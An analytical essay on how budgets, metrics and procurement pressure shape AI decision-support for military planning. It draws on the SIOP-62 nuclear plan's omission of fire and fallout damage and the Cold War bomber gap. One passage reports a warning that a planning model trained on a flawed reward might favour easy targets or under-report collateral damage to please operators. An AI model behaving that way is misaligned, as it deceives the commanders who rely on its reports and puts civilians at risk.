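# How institutional incentives shape military AI for war planning and decision support

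## How war plans are made, and where incentives enter

A war plan turns a political aim, such as reopening a strait or driving an army out of a province, into tasks for particular ships, aircraft and units. A planning staff writes it for a commander, who answers to civilian leaders. Computers help with this work through decision-support systems, software that gathers information, ranks options or drafts plans for a human who makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates these systems to the 1970s. Early versions used elaborate decision trees that specialists built by hand. Current ones learn patterns from data, and some include a large language model, an AI model that is trained on text and can answer questions, draft plans and play roles.

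Several groups decide what AI for war planning should do. An office writes the requirement, a company builds software to meet it, a headquarters uses the software, and legislators fund it. All of them have budgets, careers or contracts that benefit more from some decisions than others. These institutional incentives affect whether war planners have good enough reason to account for all of a war's effects, a problem much older than AI. A strike that achieves its military aim can also kill civilians, bring retaliation, widen the war or leave land unusable for decades.

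### From a political aim to a plan

Suppose a president orders the navy to stop a hostile state's boats from attacking merchant ships. Under US joint doctrine, the staff begins with mission analysis, in which it works out what the order requires, what it forbids and what is still unknown. Intelligence officers describe the enemy's boats, bases and likely intentions. Planners then write several alternative plans, called courses of action, for the commander. The navy might escort the merchant ships, bomb the boats in port or mine the harbour. The staff tests each plan in a wargame, a structured exercise in which people or models play opposing sides and deal with the consequences of each other's decisions. An officer playing the enemy can ask what the mines would achieve if the boats had already sailed. The staff then compares the plans, often in a table of weighted criteria, and the commander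 chooses one. For an operation of this size, the defence secretary and the president approve the choice. The staff writes detailed orders, the forces carry them out, and a review of the results informs the next round of planning.

Decision-support software can be used at nearly every step of planning. According to Wood and colleagues, it first turns raw intelligence into a coherent picture, then generates, evaluates and ranks courses of action. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists six functions. The software takes in data of every kind, produces insights for particular users, lets those users build their own displays, automates much of the work of carrying out a decision, shares one body of information among headquarters, and passes data directly to other military systems. A model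 can also play the enemy in a wargame.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's most detailed case is the joint air tasking cycle, the 72-hour routine US forces use to plan a day of air strikes. Staff spend the first 12 hours on objectives and guidance. Between 60 and 36 hours before the flying starts, they draw up and rank a target list, which routinely runs to hundreds of entries. From 48 to 18 hours before, they match targets to weapons, and weapons to aircraft, crews and tankers. They spend six more hours writing the orders, down to call signs and radio frequencies. The flying then lasts 24 hours, with damage assessment during and after it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think algorithms like those that route parcels for FedEx could cut scheduling from 12–18 hours to a few, and that software could write the orders almost automatically. They leave the choice of weapons and tactics to experienced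 people.

One expected gain directly affects civilians. Planners have mostly kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies at different headquarters become inconsistent. If new intelligence moves a building to the no-strike list, a planner with last night's copy may still have it bombed. A single shared database would fix this without anyone having to change what they value.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not cover the objectives at the start of the cycle or the assessment at the end, where a staff decides what success means. They also do not say what commanders will do with the hours saved. Whether a staff uses them to check the plan and try alternatives or just goes faster depends on what its superiors reward. The two researchers list pressure to cut time and people further among the risks.

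### Who pays, who builds, who tests

In the United States, Congress approves military funding and the Pentagon, the Department of Defense (also titled the Department of War since September 2025), spends it. Private firms build much of the software. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how quickly AI companies entered defence work. In the last two months of 2024, Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to defence and intelligence agencies through the data firm Palantir, Meta opened its Llama models to similar customers, and OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril. Scale AI, one of Meta's partners, advertised its version of Llama for "planning military or intelligence operations". The users of such software are mostly staff officers and analysts at headquarters.

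Testing is done partly by the system's builder and the office that bought it, and both would like it to pass. In 1983 Congress created a separate Pentagon post, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee operational testing, meaning independent trials of whether a system works in realistic use rather than whether it meets its specification. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee wants that office to check autonomous and AI-enabled systems, in the same year that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard assessment framework for AI models, as the legal research group LawAI notes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, urge the Pentagon to pay for more testing until that framework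 exists.

The people who would be bombed, or hit in retaliation, hold none of these positions. Someone inside the system has to speak for them, and that person needs an official post and a commander who will listen.

### The objective, the measure and the decision to field

Incentives enter when people write the objective, choose the measure of success, and decide that the system is ready to field.

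Officials who write requirements take cues from their superiors. The stated purpose of the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, is to modernise and manage software "to maximize lethality in an era of software-defined warfare". No planning tool uses that phrase as its formula, and the instruction covers software across the whole department, but a programme manager who reads it knows which benefits to put at the top of a funding request. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the president gives "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" among his reasons for adopting AI. It matters which of these phrases ends up in the requirement and the test plan.

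Success in war is hard to observe, so staffs use a proxy measure. They count something easy, such as targets struck or users logged in, in place of the result they want. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, observes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that war colleges teach officers to set clear goals and objective measures of effectiveness. In practice, the goals shift, people dispute them, and military organisations end up measuring their own performance.

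The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In Vietnam, American commanders treated enemy dead as a sign of progress and rewarded units for high counts, so units reported high counts.

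Suppose a staff ranks three courses of action. It first scores each by targets destroyed, then scores them again with a penalty for each expected civilian death.

| Course of action | Targets destroyed | Expected civilian deaths | Score, deaths ignored | Score, one target off per death | Score, two targets off per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 40 | 10 | −20 |
| B | 34 | 8 | 34 | 26 | 18 |
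| C | 25 | 2 | 25 | 23 | 21 |

A ranks first when the score leaves out deaths. B overtakes it once a death is weighted at more than about 0.27 of a target, and C ranks first once the weight exceeds 1.5. Including harm in the score therefore requires someone to choose its weight, and the ranking depends on that choice.

Suppose A's planners learn that the score decides which plan goes forward. They start counting every building in a compound as a separate target, which raises their total from 40 to 60. At one target per death, A now scores 30 and ranks first again, although the planned strikes haven't changed. Lowering the estimate of deaths would have the same effect.

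Real staffs don't subtract deaths from targets like this. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but it sets no numerical ratio between the two. But staffs routinely use weighted tables to compare options, and software that ranks options applies some standard, whether or not anyone has written it down.

Training can build the same fault into the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system trained on a slightly wrong reward might learn to favour low-value targets that are easy to confirm, or to under-report collateral damage because that is what operators like to hear. Researchers have seen failures of these kinds in experiments with advanced models. The military examples are a plausible extrapolation from those results.

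The next step is deciding whether to field the system. In NSPM-11, the White House tells agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay" and gives them 120 days to revise procurement so that new models arrive quickly. It also demands rigorous testing and sets the same deadline for agencies to submit standard test methods for review, so the faster procurement process was due while the test methods were still drafts. An official who holds up a system can expect to be questioned about the delay. A death that another month of testing would have prevented happens later, in someone else's area of responsibility, and an investigation may never trace it to the decision to field the system. The same is true when a soldier dies because a useful tool was still in review, which is the main argument for faster adoption.

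### Why armed forces behave as they do

Scholars disagree about what drives war planning. One school starts from the organisation's own needs. Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis, that governments act largely through organisations running set routines. Soviet crews, for example, laid out their missile sites in Cuba in the pattern they used at home, though no strategist would have chosen a layout that helped American analysts recognise the sites. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that such organisations seek size, wealth, autonomy and less uncertainty. Offensive plans serve those ends because an attacker can fight according to its own plan and needs more resources of every kind. Scott Sagan studied close calls in the US nuclear force for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that organisations had good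 reasons to explain accidents away, so they learned too little from them. Lynn Eden's concept of the organisational frame, the shared assumptions that determine which problems an organisation studies and which it leaves out, belongs to the same school.

One objection to explaining war plans by institutional incentives is that states also face real enemies. Posen compared the organisational account with balance-of-power theory, which holds that states adjust to the threats around them. He found that civilians intervened when danger grew. In the late 1930s, British ministers pushed money towards fighters and air defence while much of the air force's leadership wanted bombers, and in 1940 the fighters won the Battle of Britain. An organisation under real threat, overseen by attentive civilians, can plan rather well. On this view, a fast AI programme may simply be a sensible response to a rival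 that is also moving fast.

Other critics think armed forces are mostly just slow to change. The 72-hour air tasking timeline dates from the Vietnam War, and an Air Force manual reaffirmed it in 2024. *Beyond Targeting*, by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, gives a first-hand account of General Tommy Franks repeatedly losing patience with the wait during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The paper names culture, budgets, procurement rules and entrenched contractors as harder obstacles than the technology. For air tasking and ammunition supply, it ranks data locked in individual units' files as the top obstacle. If it is right, inertia can kill civilians too, by leaving no-strike lists out of date.

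These explanations can all apply to the same headquarters, but they predict different behavior. If the desire for budget and autonomy drives decisions, we would expect flattering measures and weak tests even without pressure from an enemy. If rivalry with an enemy drives them, effort would follow the threat and ease when better intelligence lowers the estimate of it. Inertia would leave good tools unused, including tools that would spare civilians.

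Lindsay argues that how far anyone can automate a task, whatever their motives, depends on how orderly institutions have already made it. AI makes prediction easier, but a decision also needs data for the prediction and judgement about which outcomes to prefer, and these become the scarce inputs. Commercial firms can often supply both because laws, technical standards and settled expectations keep their environment predictable. In war, enemies lie, change their methods and attack the data itself, while people on the same side disagree about aims. Lindsay therefore expects the best results in logistics, personnel, administration and similar work. He also points out that services and contractors gain from overselling AI, while doubts about it are too scattered to have as much influence.

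Parts of Lindsay's argument are out of date. He was writing when ChatGPT was new, and he took from earlier research the view that machine learning suits tasks without long chains of reasoning over background knowledge. Current language models routinely handle such chains. His point about judgement has held up better, because better prediction cannot settle how many targets a civilian death is worth. Air tasking also fits his argument, since it is a rigid, well-documented routine and the main obstacle left to automating it is untidy data. Retaliation and escalation (a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to nuclear use) lack the order of target lists and flight schedules, so automation may help most with counting targets and least with forecasting what the enemy does next.

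### Four tests of adequate weight

Consequence assessment means estimating what an action will cause beyond its military aim: civilian harm, retaliation, escalation, and lasting political or environmental damage. Almost any headquarters can claim to do some of it. Four questions help to tell whether the work carries weight:

- Do the expected consequences appear in the score, or whatever else ranks the options?
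- Does anybody have the job of estimating them, with the time and data to do it?
- Can the estimate change the plan?
- Does anybody go back afterwards and compare the estimate with what happened?

If the harm estimate isn't part of the score, staff can easily skip it when time is short. If nobody is assigned to make the estimate, it comes from the people who wrote the plan, even though it might lead to the plan's rejection. The third question matters because an estimate that arrives after approval can't inform that decision. If nobody later compares the estimates with the actual harm, a staff can underestimate harm for years in good faith.

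Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain the technology with an invented strike, which shows how the questions apply. The system in their example gives analysts a ranked target list with a collateral damage estimate beside each entry. It also designs strike options to minimise risk to civilians and friendly forces, so civilian harm is part of the scoring. When the target prepares to move, the munition now available has a larger blast radius, and a commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the new estimate against the chance of losing the target. The estimate can change the plan if they have time to question it. The example doesn't mention retaliation or escalation, and nobody returns to the site to count the dead. The illustration is short, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways are worried about these systems, and that even they left so much out suggests how naturally people focus on the strike itself.

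### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The best-known American rules in this area are about weapons. DoD Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, governs the development and fielding of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that a weapon must be tested again if the way it operates changes, for instance through machine learning, and that covered systems need a review by senior officials in addition to the normal one.

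The directive does not cover software that only makes recommendations, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways say includes systems that analyse intelligence, generate target recommendations or present ranked courses of action. They attribute this gap to a presumption that such systems leave human judgement intact, which they think is mistaken because the system frames the choice before the human sees it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, likewise describes the directive as lacking specific testing protocols for AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further than closing the gap by classifying the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

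There is a fair case against putting all decision-support tools through a weapons review. The category includes ammunition planners as well as target recommenders, and reviewing the harmless planners would slow them for little gain. Wood and colleagues argue for rules that name particular systems and uses, since one system's faults often do not occur in another. This supports covering target recommenders and course-of-action tools by name, which would be narrower than the CSIS proposal but considerably broader than the 2023 directive.

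The exclusion is clear in the 2023 text but unconfirmed for any later version. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an updated directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and yearly reviews after that. On 24 July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treated the revision as still under way and found it unclear where software that proposes courses of action would fall.

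Congress is also drafting legislation. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's bill would write the directive's review process into law, require records of the data and logic used to select targets, and bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from nuclear targeting. The House Armed Services Committee has a draft section titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems". The title is broad enough to include planning software, but whether the section covers it depends on the text.

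Erskine and Miller find that international talks on military AI have concentrated on weapons in battle and have rarely addressed systems that would advise leaders on whether to go to war. But at a 2024 summit in Seoul, 61 states endorsed a non-binding text that lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks.

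## The US nuclear war plan and the fire damage it left out

In 1960 the United States wrote its first plan for using all its nuclear forces together, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62). Planners calculated blast damage in detail but did not count the fires that nuclear explosions start or the radioactive dust (fallout) that comes down afterwards. They therefore underestimated the damage each weapon would do, so the plan called for more weapons and understated the expected death toll.

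### Building the plan

Before the United States had a single nuclear war plan, the Air Force, the Navy and the regional commands planned their own strikes and often aimed at the same places. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed one target list and one plan. He wanted the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, to write it. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes declassified records, the Army, Navy and Marines wanted the Joint Chiefs to keep control. The Air Force answered that the job needed large computers, which SAC had. SAC won in August 1960. Two months later, a Navy inquiry concluded that SAC used computers for less than 5% of its targeting work.

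The new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff drew officers from every service, but it worked at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska under SAC's commander, General Thomas Power. So Power commanded most of the country's nuclear weapons and also oversaw the calculation of how many it needed.

President Eisenhower had approved this arrangement, though he was uneasy about where nuclear planning was heading. In 1958, after a briefing on an attack that put one weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, he said there was "obviously a limit" to the devastation human beings could endure. He asked for a study of alternatives. The study group reported that only an "optimum mix" of military and city targets would let the United States "prevail". George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, noted that by "prevail" the group meant killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about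 100 million Chinese. Eisenhower still accepted the mix as the basis for planning.

The staff began with a list of enemy installations. Analysts grouped neighbouring ones into "target islands" and chose an aiming point, or ground zero, for each. The Joint Chiefs' policy set the damage planners had to achieve. Censors removed the exact figures, but the National Security Archive reconstructs them from an earlier draft. By that reconstruction, the plan needed a 90% probability of achieving each of three goals, which were severe damage to nuclear forces, moderate damage to government and military control centres, and the destruction of half the industrial floor space in urban areas. Enough weapons also had to have at least a 75% chance of reaching the point of release. To meet these figures, planners assigned several weapons to one ground zero. They then wrote a timing sheet for every bomber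 and missile so that the explosions wouldn't destroy weapons still on their way.

If the United States struck first, on warning of a Soviet attack, it would send its full force of more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets. If it retaliated with only the forces on high alert, it would send 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. The targets included at least 130 cities. The official history in Burr's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) gives 1,043 ground zeroes, 706 of them in the Soviet Union.

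### How the damage criteria multiplied weapons

Suppose one weapon has a probability p of doing the required damage. If weapons succeed or fail independently, n of them give a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ that at least one succeeds. To reach a required probability P, a planner needs

n = log(1 − P) ÷ log(1 − p)

weapons. Lowering P from 90% to 70% cuts n almost in half, whatever p is, and raising it to 99% doubles n. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, gave the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, the same figures in February 1961: half the force for 70%, twice the force for 99%. For 202 ground zeroes the planners went up to 97%, which by this formula takes about half as many weapons again as 90%.

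Leaving out fire lowers p, the calculated chance that one weapon succeeds, which can raise the number of weapons needed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bomber has a three in four chance of getting through, and its bomb then has a two in three chance of doing the required damage by blast. One weapon succeeds half the time, so a 90% chance of success requires four weapons. If counting fire raises the bomb's chance to 14 in 15, one weapon succeeds 70% of the time and two are enough.

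The actual savings in weapons from counting fire damage would have varied a lot by target. Fire doesn't help a bomber reach its target, and it does little damage to a runway or a buried command post. Most of the alert force's targets were military. Eden (2004), in *City on Fire*, argues that ignoring fire let the planners demand a far larger arsenal than necessary. She is surely right that it raised the number of weapons they could demand, but outsiders can't calculate by how much because the target list is still secret.

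Other rules also raised the number of weapons assigned to each target. Planners counted no damage from weapons that missed, though Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, pointed out that "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". They also gave no credit for extra weapons that succeeded. In the example above, four bombers with a 75% chance of getting through would deliver three bombs on average, though the requirement needs only one to succeed. McNamara saw this at his first briefing and worried about "fantastic" levels of fallout. When he asked how many weapons the staff would assign to a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed with one bomb of 22 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), the answer was three of 80 kilotons each.

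### The objections of 1960 and 1961

Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, visited Power's staff in November 1960 with a letter from Eisenhower that obliged them to cooperate. In his report to the president, reproduced in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), he wrote that the staff "used blast effects as the only criterion of damage" and neglected heat, the resulting fires and fallout. He thought the damage criteria produced "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". He also questioned sending five weapons at a Soviet base in retaliation, when its bombers might already have left. Still, he considered the plan the best anyone could expect in the time available and advised putting it into effect.

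Eisenhower told his naval aide that the briefing "frightened the devil out of me". Defence secretary Thomas Gates had an aide write to Power that counting only blast damage might be inflating the number of weapons required. Burke told his admirals that the damage to some facilities at Hiroshima would not have met the plan's standard, even though they never worked again. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, feared that fallout would reach friendly countries and his own troops.

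The Navy had its own interest in criticizing the plan. Burke had fought to keep nuclear planning out of SAC's hands, and he wanted a larger part in it for his carriers. A plan that needed fewer and smaller weapons would have hurt the Air Force more than the Navy. But Kistiakowsky had no service to defend, and he reached the same conclusions. General David Shoup of the Marines, the service with the smallest nuclear role, raised the bluntest objection. When he saw that the first attack would kill tens of millions of Chinese, he asked Power whether the plan could spare China if China wasn't fighting. Power reportedly answered that he hoped nobody would think of it, "because it would really screw up the plan".

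The people who could object included a president, a defence secretary and the heads of three services. Most of them did, but too late to stop the plan. The Joint Chiefs approved it in December 1960, about a week after their briefing, and it took effect on 1 April 1961. On 20 January 1961, his last day in office, Gates forwarded Kistiakowsky's report to the Joint Chiefs. According to Burr, Power was unimpressed and resolved to carry on under the existing guidance. McNamara obtained more options in the next plan, SIOP-63, including attacks that avoided cities at first. But that plan kept the 90% standard of severe damage for nuclear sites and assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

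The planners had a serious argument for erring on the high side, since aircraft from a surviving Soviet bomber base could destroy American cities. Twining held that "any error in judgment" should be on the safe side. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, which studied weapon effects for the Pentagon, also found that the damage the alert force would do to industry met the standard without greatly exceeding it. However, the agency considered only one weapon per facility, while the plan often assigned several.

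### Why planners counted blast but not fire

A nuclear explosion gives off an intense flash of heat that sets fire to paper, curtains and furnishings across a wide area. The blast wave arrives seconds later, blowing out some fires and starting others by breaking gas lines and overturning stoves. If enough fires burn at once, the hot air rising above them draws in wind from all sides at up to hurricane speed. The separate fires then become one mass fire, or firestorm, whose heat and carbon monoxide can kill people in shelters. A firestorm burned about 4.5 square miles of Hiroshima.

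American experts knew this. In 1952 three analysts at RAND, then the Air Force's civilian research arm, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city must be expected to cause a firestorm as far as four miles out. Officials up to President Truman were briefed on their study. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden asks why such knowledge never reached the war plans.

Her answer is the planners' organisational frame, their shared assumptions about what to study. Air Force intelligence had learned to predict bomb damage during the Second World War, and its studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki reinforced its focus on blast. By the early 1950s its analysts had a system of "vulnerability numbers", which rated how well a type of structure withstood blast. Because the system predicted blast damage quite accurately, they kept using it and collected more blast data to improve it. They believed that nuclear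 weapons could cause mass fires, but they thought fire involved too many unknowns to predict, and without research those unknowns remained.

*Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (Postol, 1986) describes the houses built for the nuclear tests in Nevada. Builders painted them white to reflect the flash, fitted metal blinds and left out gas and electricity, so that fire wouldn't spoil the measurements of blast. This was a sensible way to isolate the effects of blast, but nobody ran an equally serious programme on fire, and the photographs of collapsing, unburned houses became the public picture of nuclear damage.

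The habit of focusing on blast also spread beyond the Air Force. State Department diplomats, who had no bomber budget to protect, still described destruction mainly in terms of blast when they briefed their superiors on nuclear weapons in 1957.

### One weapon over Washington

Eden compares blast and fire damage using the example of a 300-kiloton weapon, about twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. The blast would crush the Pentagon and could collapse nearby office buildings. She estimates that within tens of minutes a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, including much of central Washington.

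How fire damage compares with blast damage depends on the level of blast damage counted. Engineers measure blast by overpressure, the extra air pressure at the front of the wave, in pounds per square inch (psi). Heavy damage to structures starts at about 20 psi, while 5 psi wrecks an ordinary wooden house. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) calculates the radius of the 20-psi circle, for a weapon detonated at the most damaging height, as 280 metres multiplied by the cube root of the yield in kilotons. For 300 kilotons, the radius is 1.9 kilometres and the area about 4 square miles. Postol puts the 5-psi radius of a one-megaton weapon at four miles, which can be scaled down for smaller yields by the same cube-root rule.

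| Weapon | Area above 20 psi (sq mi) | Area above 5 psi (sq mi) | Estimated mass fire (sq mi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kilotons | 4 | 22 | 40–65 |
| 1 megaton | 10 | 50 | 175 |

The fire from the Washington weapon covers nine to fifteen times the area of heavy blast damage, but only about two to three times the area in which houses collapse. The blast figures assume burst heights that spread blast damage over a larger area than Eden's would, so the ratios in her case would be slightly higher.

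Larger weapons widen the gap between the areas damaged by fire and by blast. Blast energy fills a volume, so its range grows with the cube root of the yield. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, so in clear air its range grows with the square root. The ratio of burned to blasted area therefore rises with the cube root of the yield. SIOP-62's planners assumed an average yield of 3.8 megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, which would make the ratio around six times as large as at Hiroshima. Haze would lower the ratio, and so would bursting the weapons at the surface, as the planners assumed for all of them. Surface bursts set less on fire and produce far more fallout.

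### Deaths and fallout

The government's standard method of estimating deaths applied the casualty rate at each level of overpressure in Hiroshima to other cities. Postol replaced it with a simple model in which nearly everybody inside the fire zone dies. For large airbursts in or near American cities, he estimated two to four times as many deaths, with far fewer injured because the fire would kill people who had survived the blast. He also found that a limited attack on industry could kill two to three times as many people as the government expected from an attack aimed at the population.

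The journalist Fred Kaplan, who saw Burke's files before the Navy closed them again, found estimates for SIOP-62 of 175 million dead from the alert force and 285 million from the full force. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives a different estimate from the period, of 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths. Multiplying these totals by Postol's factor would be wrong, because his scenario used airbursts over other cities and many of the people in his fire zones would already be in the blast count. But the National Security Archive advises caution with the staff's casualty figures because they rest mainly on blast.

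Fallout may have been a bigger omission than fire damage, because the plan relied on surface bursts. The planners had a rule to limit such bursts in Soviet satellite countries, but according to their official history, radiation would still have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' own dosage limits. Neither the excess radiation nor the extra deaths lowered the plan's score, so the plan fails the first of the four tests of adequate weight, which is whether expected harm affects how planners rank their options.

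### The attempt to add fire, and the dispute over it

Power's staff answered its critics in June 1961, writing that firestorms "may or may not occur", depending on local conditions. They noted that Hiroshima had had a firestorm but argued that Nagasaki had not. Postol disputes the claim about Nagasaki, which he describes as "Hiroshima in a fireplace" because its sloping valley worked like a chimney and drew the fire uphill.

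The physicist Harold Brode reopened the question in the late 1970s. In a 1983 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, he and Richard Small argued that a nuclear burst starts so many fires at once that they are sure to become a large area fire. Weather and civil defence would change the details, but they thought planners could predict fire "with useful consistency", about as reliably as blast. Over the following decade, Brode's group developed a method for adding fire to the vulnerability numbers. In the early 1990s, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the research. He told Eden, "To my mind, fire is gravy." He didn't believe fire was predictable and saw no need to measure it.

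The defence scientists Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015) make the best case for the planners in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*. They say the military left fire out because it was hard to quantify, and years of work failed to produce a prediction tool that planners could rely on. Blast damage depends less than fire damage on a building's contents or the day's weather. A commander who must destroy a particular headquarters wants to count only the damage he can be sure of. They add that modern cities of concrete and steel may resist firestorms better than Hiroshima did.

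Postol acknowledges that the radius of a possible fire zone is highly uncertain and that cloud or fog could change it. But a planner who leaves fire out in effect estimates fire damage at zero, and Hiroshima had already shown that this estimate could be badly wrong. Blast predictions have errors too. Frankel and his co-authors point out that the usual tools assume flat, smooth ground and ignore how buildings and hills alter the blast wave.

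A low estimate of damage is cautious when judging whether a target will be destroyed, but reckless when judging how many civilians will die. Frankel and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they think existing knowledge is too weak to predict fire at a given target but good enough for a statistical estimate of its share in the total destruction. The planning staff could have kept blast as its standard for destroying targets and reported fire deaths separately. Colley's remark suggests why it didn't. He expected fire to make everything worse and saw no reason to include an estimate of how much worse in the plan.

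### Inherited habit or self-interest?

Some of the evidence for self-interest comes from inside the planning staff. Admiral Roy Johnson, its deputy director from 1961 to 1963, recalled that SAC's people wanted to "kill, overkill, overkill" because it built up SAC's prestige and created a need for more forces and a larger budget. Johnson was a Navy officer describing a rival nearly twenty years later, so his account is easier to dismiss than a letter written in 1957 by Captain John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission. Morse wrote that a Pentagon study had found that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all the effects of an explosion. He reported that the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy.

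Other facts don't fit this explanation. The habit of counting blast was older than SAC's fight for control of the plan, and people with nothing to gain from more bombers shared it. Frankel and colleagues observe that the nuclear community had a reason to include fire, since each weapon would then count as more effective. That would have been useful in the early 1990s, when arsenals were shrinking, but Colley ended the research then.

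Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who had studied nuclear effects, wrote in *Whole World on Fire*, a hostile 2005 review in Physics Today, that specialists had long known about fire and that Eden and Postol had mistaken this for a conspiracy. Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that he had misdescribed both her Washington scenario and her argument. Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, called Eden's book carefully researched but admitted that he was not disinterested. Zimmerman is right that experts knew about fire, but this is consistent with Eden's theory, which explains how an organisation can know a fact and still leave it out of its calculations.

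Inherited habit explains the original omission of fire damage better than self-interest does. It accounts for the timing and for the diplomats without assuming that anyone hid anything. Self-interest explains more of what happened after Kistiakowsky, Gates and Burke pointed out the gap. By then the staff knew about it, and the men responsible for correcting it belonged to the command that would have had to justify its weapons again. Meanwhile, inflated estimates of Soviet missiles were increasing demand for those weapons. Secrecy protected both the habit and the self-interest because few outside experts could see the method, let alone test it.

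### What official bodies say now

Fire also matters because soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the war. Scientists in the 1980s named this effect nuclear winter. Congress ordered a new review of the evidence in the defence act for fiscal 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. Its committee set out four scenarios, from a single warhead to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, 400 of which would explode in or beside urban areas. The committee criticised many earlier studies for assuming arsenals far larger than today's.

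The committee traced the chain from explosion to fire, smoke, climate, crops and society, and found that uncertainty builds up at every step. The uncertainty is relatively greater for fire and its emissions, and for how people and economies would respond. Researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain or how rubble burns, and the standard public handbook on weapon effects dates from 1977. The committee recommended that government agencies organise projects in which different teams run their models on the same cases and compare results, as climate scientists do.

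It did no modelling of its own, though, and gave no death toll or temperature change for any of its scenarios. Its terms of reference also excluded fallout. Sixty-five years after Kistiakowsky's report, Congress had an official account of what scientists don't know about fire but still no official estimate of its effects. Part of the reason is a lack of funding. Frankel and colleagues reckon that less than 0.5% of US spending on nuclear weapons went to research on their effects, and that no funding agency has ever been interested in the social, political and full economic effects. The United Nations has since appointed a scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war, and its report is due in 2027.

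## The bomber and missile gaps, and today's talk of an AI arms race

Intelligence officers in Washington overestimated how many long-range weapons the Soviet Union would have, while war planners in Nebraska underestimated the damage each American weapon would do. Both errors supported requests for more bombers and missiles. Politicians and newspapers called the supposed Soviet leads the bomber gap (about 1955 to 1958) and the missile gap (1957 to 1961).

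### The estimates and the later counts

The bomber gap began with an air show in July 1955, when the Soviet air force flew its new Bison heavy bomber over Moscow in what looked like large numbers. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten or so aircraft, probably every Bison in existence, circled back in new formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20 and inferred a fleet of up to 40. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) instead reports that ten bombers made six passes and observers counted 60. American analysts used the sighting to estimate how fast Soviet factories were building bombers.

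Their forecasts reached 700 to 800 heavy bombers, according to Garthoff in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers. The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, secret papers that the CIA drafted and the other agencies could dissent from in footnotes. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son, who worked in the White House, compares two of these estimates. Their figures include both bombers and tankers, so the comparable actual total is about 200.

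| Year | Forecast of November 1957 | Forecast of December 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 150–250 | 100–125 |
| 1959 | 250–450 | 100–150 |
| 1960 | 400–600 | 100–200 |
| 1961 | 400–600 | 150–250 |
| 1962 | 400–600 | 200–300 |

In 1957 the Air Force argued that the forecast figures covered only bombers and that tankers would be additional. The Navy accepted only the low end of the range, 400, and the Army and the Joint Staff thought the whole range was too high. The forecasts fell after CIA analysts studied Soviet aircraft factories with the help of photographs from the U-2 spy plane.

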